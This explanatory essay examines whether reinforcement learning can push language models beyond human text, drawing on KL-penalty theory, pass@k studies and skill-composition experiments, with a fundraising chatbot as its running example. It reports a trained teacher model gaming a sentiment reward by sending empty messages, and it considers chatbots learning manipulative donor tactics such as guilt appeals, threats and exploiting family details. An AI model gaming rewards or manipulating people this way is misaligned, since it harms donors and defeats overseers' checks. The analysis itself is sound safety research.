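1. Take any program in the imitator's collection.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens. After E, it predicts that people will act exactly as a policy with nearly maximal reward would.
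3. The variant needs some extra code to recognise E, compute the reward, specify how much reward is enough and search for a policy that achieves it. Call the length of this code Δ bits. The variant's initial weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Until E happens, the original and the variant make identical predictions, so the evidence never separates them and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
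5. Every program has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.
6. RL can switch to the high-reward policy at a total KL cost of no more than Δ bits, or about 0.69 × Δ nats.

If Δ were 20, the variants would hold about one millionth of the weight, and the penalty for the switch would be at most 14 nats. This maximum would not depend on how many messages the policy then sent or how scrupulous the trusted people had been.

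A realistic Δ would be much larger than 20, since the extra code includes a search procedure. A Δ of a thousand bits would put the limit at about 690 nats, which is far too much for a single reply. But an allowance of one nat per reply would add up to that much after about 700 replies. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a long-running system that can carry over its unused allowance. Such a system could imitate people faithfully, using none of its allowance, until something unprecedented happened.

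More training data would help very little. It can make E more complicated, because simpler events will already have happened, but there will always be a simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof uses events of the form "it is now time T", such as the arrival of the trillionth message, which is new when it happens and has a very short description.

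### Close to the model, far from people

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two houses are each within a mile of the same church, they are at most two miles apart. KL divergence gives no such guarantee, so a chatbot close to a good imitation of people is not necessarily close to people (Cohen and colleagues, Proposition 1).

Suppose that human fundraisers never send a blank message, while a model trained on their writing sends one 1% of the time. Pretraining reduces KL(people‖model), which here is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Now suppose that feedback training leaves the model unchanged, so KL(new model‖model) is zero. A cautious charity would care about KL(new model‖people), which is infinite because it includes the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0).

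The reweighting formula has the same gap. It preserves the zeros of the starting model, old(y|x), and does not include human probabilities. If people would never use a tactic but it has a probability of one in a thousand under the model, the formula treats it like any other tactic with that probability.

Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a common alternative based on differences between probabilities, would do worse than KL divergence, and they do not recommend replacing KL divergence with another measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A KL penalty measured against a perfect copy would at least keep the probability of an action at zero if the trusted people would never take it.

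### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. A copy of Mixtral without this training played the student. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

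They also gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from the Mixtral base model. The usual method is to apply a penalty for each token, but they had trouble finding a penalty rate that worked. A low rate stopped constraining the teacher once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a high rate kept it from learning anything. They therefore designed the network so that it could not exceed its budget.

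A teacher might earn a high reward by encouraging the student, but with a 20-nat budget, the trained teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty turns used very few tokens, so one conversation could fit many of these small rewards. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more.

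Most of the KL divergence came from the first few blank messages. After that, the conversation had an obvious pattern, and the base model predicted that the silence would continue. With a limit of only 10 nats, the teacher could not guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to make silence more likely and partly succeeded. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit. Empty messages were then about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. They advise developers to watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

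They used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It judged the untrained base model better than the trained 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the comparison included no human raters, but most people would agree that a silent teacher is worse than one who talks.

The budget also allows a rough comparison with human text. A model that moves all its probability onto a behaviour with starting probability p uses ln(1/p) nats, so 10 nats is enough for a behaviour that starts at 1 in e^10, or 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats from human text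 but within 10 nats of the model.

They based this inference on a guess about the data, which they did not search. Web pages contain damaged transcripts, empty forms and scripts with missing lines, and a few of those might look like a silent teacher. The 10-nat teacher was also silent only some of the time. The experiment shows that a modest KL budget can allow behaviour very unlike a normal conversation, but not that the behaviour had zero probability in human writing.

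### How far this carries over to persuasion

Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not directly confirm the theorem. They did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. Silence is a simple policy whatever the reward, so finding it does not test that claim. Cohen and colleagues also say that both the base model and the RL were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The 2024 experiment leaves open whether a stronger model would give more or less weight to things people never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and again claimed only that the formal results are "plausibly relevant in practice".

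Silence is also unusually easy to learn. A blank message is a single short choice, and each one makes the next more probable. An elaborate manipulation might require the chatbot to ask about a user's family, remember the answer, invent a deadline and mention the family again at the right moment. If a routine required ten choices that each had a probability of 1 in 100, switching to it fully would use about 46 nats, more than twice the larger budget in the experiment.

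For the ideal imitator, a tactic's length is no obstacle, because the instruction "find whatever raises the most money and do it" is short even if the resulting conversation is long and intricate. The variant programs in the proof contain such an instruction, so they would give substantial probability to every step of the manipulation at once. Whether a real language model contains anything similar is the main uncertainty in applying the theorem to persuasion. If it does, elaborate tactics that no person has used could require little more divergence from the pretrained model than silence does. Otherwise, RL would have to raise the probability of each choice in the tactic separately.

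### A more pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as the reference for the KL penalty. It keeps only the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses remain about how fundraisers would reply to a donor's AI assistant:

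| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the charity | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| An appeal to guilt | 10% | 19% | 25% | 18% | 10% |
| A blank message | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average probability and sends a blank message 2% of the time. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability, so it never sends one, and it asks for help in the remaining 20% of cases. If hypothesis A is true, the lowest probability cannot exceed the true human probability, so any chatbot within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of real people. The chatbot then cannot do anything that people would never do.

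The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is among those kept. Cohen and colleagues can make this as likely as they want by keeping more hypotheses, but the imitator then requests help more often. They also have no practical way to build the imitator. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

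A commenter discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong objected that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. The commenter argued that it is easy to reward a cure for malaria, even if finding it takes steps that no person would have taken. A milder version of this problem applies to the fundraising chatbot, which could show each donor, within seconds, what every penny of the last gift had paid for. If no human fundraiser would ever write such a message, the pessimistic imitator would rule it out along with the blank messages.

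Other researchers have applied pessimism to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model adjusted so that training cannot easily exploit its mistakes. Models trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though they moved far from the starting model, so that distance is not harmful in itself. But this method protects developers only against errors in the predicted reward. If a manipulative message that no human has written raises more money, a reward model that predicts donations correctly will give it a high score.

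## Tactics too rare to sample

When feedback training misses a tactic that the model could produce, it is usually because the software never sampled that tactic. The more replies the software samples, the rarer a tactic can be and still appear.

### The chance that a tactic appears

Suppose each reply has a probability s of carrying out a certain tactic, independently of the others. The chance that none of n replies does so is (1 − s)^n, so the chance of at least one appearance is

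1 − (1 − s)^n

For example, one fundraising reply in a million might ask the donor to write an appeal to the next donor. A training run with 1,000 updates and 128 replies per update draws 128,000 replies, so it has about a 12% chance of producing that request at least once. The chance reaches 50% at about 693,000 replies and 95% at about three million. At one million replies, when the tactic no longer counts as rare, there is still a 37% chance that it hasn't appeared.

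In their work on mathematics and puzzles, Wu and colleagues call a question accessible to a model if the model's chance of answering it correctly is above a chosen threshold. The same definition works for tactics. The request for an appeal is accessible at a threshold of one in ten million but not at one in 100,000. A developer would set the threshold according to how many replies they can sample during training.

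Whether a tactic is too rare to sample depends on its probability after sampling settings are applied, and these can change it a lot. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a token has a 1% chance against a single alternative at 99%, this setting reduces its chance to about 0.05%. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which would remove that token altogether. The same model can therefore produce a tactic under some settings but not others.

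One appearance of a tactic may not be enough to learn from, because a donation after an odd request might be luck. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can confirm a correct answer immediately. If gifts have a standard deviation of 40 pence, an analyst would need about 30 appearances to tell reliably whether a tactic brings in an average of 50 pence instead of 30. For a tactic that appears in one in a million conversations, that means about 30 million conversations. A reward model could score that many replies without involving donors, but if the tactic was missing from its training conversations, its score for that tactic is an extrapolation.

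### What zero sightings prove

Failing to see a tactic puts an upper limit on its probability without showing that the probability is zero. The usual 95% limit is the value of s at which n misses in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − s)^n = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that fails a question 8,192 times in a row. Its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 1 in 2,700.

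If the charity's staff read 10,000 replies and find no threats, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 replies contain one. A chatbot that sends a million replies a year could still send nearly 300 threats. The limit holds only if the 10,000 replies were typical of the million and the staff would recognise a threat.

### Pass@k

Researchers who study whether RL can reach rare outputs mostly work with mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check each answer. Their standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

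A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@32 of about 97%. Another model that always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four scores 60% on both measures. The second model is better for someone who needs an answer on the first attempt, but not for someone who can check 32.

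At large k, pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 99.97% chance of answering any given problem correctly within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues allow that many attempts, and they warn that a checker may accept a correct final answer without examining the reasoning. They report that other researchers have proposed a stricter measure that also requires sound reasoning, and that RL compares more favourably on it.

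### The evidence for sharpening

Many researchers believe RL mainly makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce. Others believe it also expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested a literal version of sharpening without training or rewards. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Three replies with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become about 94%, 6% and 0.07%. There are too many possible answers to calculate this exactly, so they approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and tending to keep versions to which the model assigns higher probability. With this method, models without RL training came close to RL-trained ones on mathematics problems and did better on some programming tasks.

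Sharpening of this kind makes rare replies rarer, however well they work. If RL did nothing else, it would be a poor way to find unusual appeals. Reweighting by reward, by contrast, can make a rare reply common if its reward is high enough.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether literal sharpening could explain what RL does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, with RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems, where pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. When they applied Karan and Du's sampling method to the base model without RL, it did no better than choosing the most probable token each time. On an easier set of problems, the method gained 2 to 4 points across three models, while RL gained about 13. Part of the shortfall may come from the sampler rather than from sharpening itself, because on the AIME problems the sampler nearly doubled the share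 of responses that never reached a final answer.

Zhang and colleagues then let the untrained model write, but replaced its token with the RL model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the response to begin with "Alright", as the RL model's responses usually did, recovered 35%. Each replaced token also changes everything the model writes afterwards, and the responses became nearly twice as long.

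The same could be true of a persuasion tactic. A chatbot might rarely ask whether a donor has children, but usually use the answer once it has asked. RL could then make the whole tactic common just by making that one question more likely.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the model before RL, it solved all 29. However, these solutions were never rare. Before RL, the model found them in 23.5% of single attempts and solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts. RL made the answers dependable, but the result does not show whether RL can find a solution that appears once in a million attempts.

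Much of the early improvement in a related experiment by Du and colleagues was in formatting. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and appeared inside the required markers. RL raised strict accuracy from 5% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They also raised the earlier model's strict accuracy to 19% by artificially strengthening a few internal features that RL had amplified. A fundraising chatbot might similarly learn to end every message with a payment link, which could raise donations without any new tactic.

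### Questions gained and questions lost

Wu and colleagues made the broadest count, comparing models before and after RL on the same questions with up to 8,192 attempts at each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model given unusually long RL training, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The other seven trained models also lost more questions than they gained, although one lost only four and gained three.

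Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts will often solve it in one test and fail in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

The reweighting formula does not predict the losses either. Wu and colleagues show that when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the formula never makes a correct answer less probable, so expected pass@k cannot fall. The losses must come from something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that a network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on some answers can make others less probable, but they did not isolate the cause.

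One training run was tracked from start to finish on a set of olympiad problems, with 256 attempts at each. By step 30, the model solved 13 problems that it hadn't solved before training and failed 22 that it had. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. A rare appeal that a chatbot picks up early in training could likewise be gone by the end.

Training on written demonstrations did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues compared RL with training on worked solutions, using the same starting model and the same collection of mathematics problems. With 256 attempts per question, training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions solved on all six test sets, while RL reduced it on four. On one of those sets, RL solved more questions than worked solutions with a single attempt (41% against 36%) but fewer with 256 (55% against 67%). A charity that already knew of a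 rare tactic could therefore write examples of it to train the chatbot on, instead of waiting for the chatbot to produce one.

The totals hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the share of puzzles that ProRL and its starting model solved with one attempt and with the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues report for each task.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
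|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Planning box movements | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Patterns in rows of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

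In graph colouring, the model has to colour a set of linked points so that no two neighbours match. On the hard set, RL made the model succeed almost every time instead of occasionally, but the starting model could solve every puzzle given enough attempts. On the last two tasks, the starting model overtook ProRL.

### The evidence for expansion

On three of the puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Its lead on graph colouring with 20 points may disappear with more attempts, because the starting model's score rose quickly, from 76% at 2,048 attempts to 90% at 4,096. On the box-planning task, the lead was slightly wider at 16,384 attempts than at 1,024.

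ProRL (2025) makes a stronger claim, stating in its title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL argues that starting models catch up with RL-trained ones only in fields where their earlier training was already strong. Four people worked on both ProRL and the paper by Wu and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about how to mark the answers. Wu and colleagues noticed that the starting model often wrote its answers in a form the checker did not expect, such as a fraction in typesetting code, so they rewrote the instructions and cleaned up the answers before checking them. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and usually got the format right. Without these corrections, RL would seem to have added more than it did.

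ProRL's starting model had also learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model. Comparing it with the trained model therefore shows only what this round of RL added. It does not show whether ProRL went beyond the pretraining distribution or whether RL is confined to human text.

Longer training can also raise accuracy after it seems to have levelled off. Du and colleagues resumed a run at that point for 2,000 steps, and accuracy measured regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%. This suggests that short experiments underestimate RL, though higher accuracy alone cannot show whether the model solved problems that were previously out of reach.

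Another approach is to reward variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, point out that common RL methods make no progress when the starting model almost never produces a rewarded answer. They add a bonus for answers that differ from the others drawn for the same prompt. Each answer gets a vector h, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state as it processes the text. The bonus is

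hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over all the answers in the group

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose a group contains seven factual appeals, which all have the same vector of length 1, and one poem, whose vector also has length 1 but is at right angles to theirs. If λ is 1, each factual appeal gets a bonus of 1/(1 + 7), or 0.125, and the poem gets 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The bonus cannot reward a reply the software never drew, but it keeps later batches varied, which gives unusual replies more chances to appear.

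With this bonus, a model trained by Tuyls and colleagues solved as many AIME problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with standard RL solved in 256. The bonus also eliminated the usual loss of coverage when many attempts are allowed. A charity could use the same method to look for unusual appeals, but the bonus would reward unusual threats as much as unusual jokes.

These results are consistent with both views. RL clearly makes many existing answers more reliable, but in most of the comparisons, more questions go from solved to unsolved than the reverse. The gains on certain puzzles and the effect of the variety bonus suggest that some of this comes from particular training methods rather than RL in general.

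### What a low starting probability costs

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, derive how much RL training is needed depending on the starting model. They study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer, which turns a fixed internal representation of the text into token scores. Each prompt has one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. They also assume that some setting of the last layer would score each correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ, as long as the tokens so far are correct.

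Let α be the starting model's probability of giving the correct response. To raise that probability to 1 − ε, the number of responses that need a score grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

if we ignore logarithmic factors. The term 1/α is the average wait for a correct response to come up by chance. A response that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to find. The reward needed to overcome the KL penalty, by contrast, grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. For a very rare tactic with a large reward, finding it can be a much bigger obstacle than making it common afterwards.

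Training needs an enormous number of samples when the starting model does no better than choosing tokens at random. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call such cases off-support, although the probability of a correct response is not exactly zero. With a vocabulary of k tokens and a response of N tokens, random choice produces the correct response with probability 1/k^N. Even a vocabulary of 10 and a length of 20 would give odds of 1 in 10^20, and each further token would multiply the expected number of samples by ten. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no training method that can only score complete responses can avoid this growth.

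The average result across many prompts depends on the prompts where the starting model is weakest. Imagine 100 equally common kinds of donor, each of whom responds to exactly one message. For 95 kinds, the starting chatbot produces the right message at least once in 1,000 replies. For the other five, its replies are no better than random guesses. RL could reduce failures to around 5% by learning the right messages for the 95 kinds, though this would take more training if those messages were rarer than 1 in 1,000. To reduce failures much further, RL would have to find the right messages for the other five kinds, which it might never do.

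More efficient pretraining does not easily remove this barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in the worst case, a model with too few pretraining examples to reach a given error rate can also only guess on so many prompts that RL cannot reach that rate efficiently. Once the model has had enough pretraining to do better than guess on those prompts, RL can improve its average accuracy only slightly.

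Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, an open model that has been through further training, with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Both versions had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems, and the researchers take this as a sign that further training had not enabled the model to solve problems its base version couldn't. But they drew only 64 answers per problem. Zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a success rate of nearly 5%, so the results can't distinguish impossible problems from moderately difficult ones.

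The theory assumes a single correct response, which makes it too pessimistic for fundraising. Donors may respond to many different messages, and a tactic usually works however it is worded. The relevant α is then the total probability of all the messages that work, which could be far higher than the probability of any one of them.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of replies that the software draws from the number that someone has to score. They prove, for another simplified model, that clever exploration can keep the number of scored replies small even if good replies are rare. The number of drawn replies is harder to reduce. In the worst case, it grows at least in proportion to the smaller of two quantities:

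- the starting model's "coverage coefficient", which is roughly the number of replies it must draw before a good one appears by chance
- e raised to the power of the maximum reward divided by the KL penalty rate

The second quantity is about 22,000 for the £1 maximum gift and 10-pence penalty rate used earlier. Because chatbot replies are much easier to get than donors' reactions, the charity could sample a large pool of replies and try only a small, varied selection on real people.

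### Rewarding each step

The search becomes much shorter if training rewards progress as well as success. For example, a tactic might have three steps, and the chatbot might make the right choice at each step once in 100 tries, provided it got the earlier steps right.

Suppose a tactic has three steps, and the model takes each one independently with probability 1/100. The probability that all three occur in one conversation is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. If only the completed tactic earns a reward, RL gets no signal from it until the first success, which takes a million conversations on average.

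If each correct step earns a reward, the first one should appear after about 100 conversations. If RL then makes it happen half the time, the second step will follow it in one conversation out of 200. If RL also makes the second step follow the first half the time, the third will complete the tactic in one conversation out of 400. Finding all three steps therefore takes about 700 conversations, plus however many RL needs to strengthen the first two.

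Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a general version of this. When a reward model can check the response after every token, the part of the work that depends on length grows at worst in proportion to N × k instead of k^N, where N is the response length and k is the vocabulary size. For a length of 20 and a vocabulary of 10, N × k is 200 and k^N is 10^20.

They also ran a small experiment with responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. The prompts fell into 32 groups, and in four of these the starting model gave the correct response at the group's centre a probability below 1 in 10^12. RL ran for 4,000 steps with 1,024 responses per step. When only complete responses earned a reward, the probabilities for those four groups stayed near zero. This is unsurprising, because about four million draws at the starting probability would have had less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of including even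 one success. When each step of the response earned a reward, the average probability for the four groups rose.

In the theory, however, the step rewards come from a reward model that checks whether the response so far matches the beginning of the correct one. For a persuasion tactic, only someone who already knew the whole tactic could write such a check. These rewards can therefore teach a chatbot a known tactic, but they cannot help it discover one that nobody has thought of.

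A reward model that predicts the effect of each reply, like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' political study, does not need to contain a plan, but it helps RL find a multi-step tactic only if the early steps improve the prediction by themselves. A question about a donor's children may not change the expected gift until the chatbot uses the answer. If the question annoys the donor, it may even lower the expected gift for a while, and the step rewards would then steer RL away from the tactic. The reward model could learn that the question leads to a larger gift later, but probably only from conversations that contain the rest of the tactic.

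### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert commentators with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo included a neural network trained to predict the moves of human players. According to press accounts citing the program's developers at DeepMind, this network gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000.

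If that figure is right, the move was rare under a model of human play but far from impossible. Ten thousand samples from the network would have had a 63% chance of including it, and 30,000 samples a 95% chance. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 free points on the board would have picked move 37 about thirty times as often as the network.

AlphaGo could find the move without relying on chance. Go has so few legal moves that AlphaGo's search could examine some to which the network gave a low probability. It also estimated the chance of winning from the resulting positions, which gave it feedback long before the end of the game. Because the rules of Go are exact, AlphaGo could practise against itself as often as its computers allowed.

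The fundraising chatbot cannot examine every possible message, has no exact rules for how a donor will react, and cannot repeat the same conversation thousands of times with the same person. It could practice that way on simulated donors, but RL would then find rare tactics that work on the simulation, and the charity would still have to find out whether they work on people.

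## New combinations of familiar moves

A tactic can be too rare to sample even when each of its moves is common in fundraising conversations. Feedback training might lead a chatbot to such a tactic more easily than to one with rare moves, because the chatbot can already make each move and only has to combine them.

### More combinations than conversations

Zeng and colleagues' fundraising system chooses among 27 labels, which allow 27 × 26 × 25 = 17,550 ordered sequences of three different labels. Even if each of the 1,017 conversations in PersuasionForGood contained ten sequences found in no other conversation, 42% of the possible sequences would be missing from the dataset.

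A larger corpus would soon include the missing triples, but not the missing longer sequences. The table assumes that each move appears independently in 5% of conversations and that all orders are equally likely.

| Moves combined | Possible sequences from 27 moves | A given set appears once in | A given sequence appears once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,550 | 8,000 conversations | 48,000 conversations |
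| 4 | 421,200 | 160,000 conversations | 3.8 million conversations |
| 5 | 9,687,600 | 3.2 million conversations | 384 million conversations |

A million conversations would include each move about 50,000 times and a given set of three moves about 125 times. The chance that any of them would include a given five moves in a particular order is only about 1 in 400.

Some combinations are missing because nobody has thought of them, some because fundraisers tried them and raised less, and some because fundraisers would be ashamed to use them. RL that rewards donations would not reinforce the combinations that raised less, but it could reinforce the other two kinds.

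### Why a model can write what nobody wrote

Suppose that half of all fundraisers always ask donors about children and never ask for a donation equal to the price of a breakfast, while the other half do the reverse. No human conversation contains both moves, so a perfect imitation would never make the breakfast request after asking about children. A cruder model that considers only the donor's latest reply might make the request with probability one half, whether or not it had asked about children. It would then use both moves in a quarter of its conversations.

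Real models are somewhere in between. They base their predictions on earlier messages, but they use the same parameters for every conversation, so what they learn about a move in one setting carries over to others. A combination that is absent from human text can therefore be fairly common in a model's output.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give two conditions under which a reward favours such a combination. The model must already produce it sometimes, and outputs that contain it must succeed more often than outputs that don't. Let p be the share of all outputs that contain the combination, Δ the difference in success rates, and S the overall success rate. The combination's share of the successful outputs then exceeds p by

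p × (1 − p) × Δ / S

Suppose a combination appears in one conversation in 8,000, and 60% of donors who encounter it give something, compared with 40% of the others. It then appears in about one in 5,300 of the conversations that end in a gift. If developers trained each new model to copy exactly those conversations from the previous one, the odds of the combination appearing would grow by half each round. After 23 rounds, it would appear in more than half of all conversations. This assumes each round has enough conversations for the combination to appear.

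### Training on the parts alone

Researchers have tested recombination with mathematics, programming and invented puzzles, where they can teach skills separately and control which combinations the model practises.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) used RL to train an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on pairs of mathematical skills, with no training problem that required both. In one pair, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. In the test, it had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

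RL greatly improved most of the separate skills. For example, accuracy on a task about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Gains on problems that combined skills were mostly small, around 6 points, and there was none on problems about divisors of polynomials. In further tests on the most successful pairs, the gains were 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in a pair with a similar one removed much of the gain, and replacing both often eliminated or reversed it, so the model had not acquired a general ability to combine skills.

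A later study with the same lead author, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), had a very different result. It used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball and report its exact position at a given time. The training set had 1,000 problems for each of six separate complications, including a moving container, a rotating container, gravity, and several balls at once. The test problems combined complications that had appeared only separately in training, such as gravity in a moving container. Before RL, the model's programs almost never passed all the checks on these problems, but 60–70% did afterwards.

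The same model failed when the problem called for a different approach. On test problems with special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path forever, the model's pass rate stayed near zero. In *OMEGA*, too, accuracy after RL was often 0% on problems that required the model to abandon a familiar method. On one such set of problems, about matrix rank, the model scored 70% before RL and 30 points lower afterward. RL had made the model more reliable at using a familiar method, but apparently also less likely to abandon it when a problem required another.

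Even very simple steps can be hard for a model to chain together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. One version was trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

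Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. But He and colleagues also tested tasks in which the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the individual steps, yet as problems grew, the version trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task. It lacked practice in keeping earlier results and recalling them at the right point.

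### Training on whole combinations

Results improve when RL rewards success on combined tasks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a skill as predicting what a function does to a string of letters, such as reversing or repeating it. The functions have meaningless names like "func_16", as a blog post of the same title (2025) explains. The model first learns what each function does, and later problems do not repeat the definitions. These problems, and therefore combinations of them, should be absent from the pretraining data.

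Yuan and colleagues reported in an early account that a model trained with RL on single functions got better at those functions but still failed to combine them. When the model was trained with RL on combinations of two functions, it could also solve unseen combinations, including combinations of more than two. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced neither result.

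Kong and colleagues used the same 24 functions and added ten rules for passing results from one step to another. They first trained a model on written solutions to three-step problems. They then used RL to train one copy on single steps and another on three-step problems, and tested all versions on unseen four-step problems.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Written solutions only | 4.8% |
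| Written solutions, then RL on single steps | 14.8% |
| Written solutions, then RL on three-step problems | 42.6% |

RL on single steps helped, but RL on combinations produced almost four times the gain. Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the RL problems and then put them back. Practising the functions alone did not restore performance on long problems, but practising them in combinations largely did.

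The effect also appears with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training problems made by joining two existing ones, so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. On problems made by joining three parts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after ordinary RL and 69.4% after RL that included the joined pairs. A 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 58.5% to 78.4%.

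The arrangement of the parts matters as well as their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After RL, the model could solve problems with tree shapes it had not seen in training. But it mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and it stayed unreliable on some lopsided trees even when it could solve other trees of the same depth. A chatbot might likewise learn to use two moves and then a request well before it learns a plan in which each move depends on all the previous ones.

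### What the model must know beforehand

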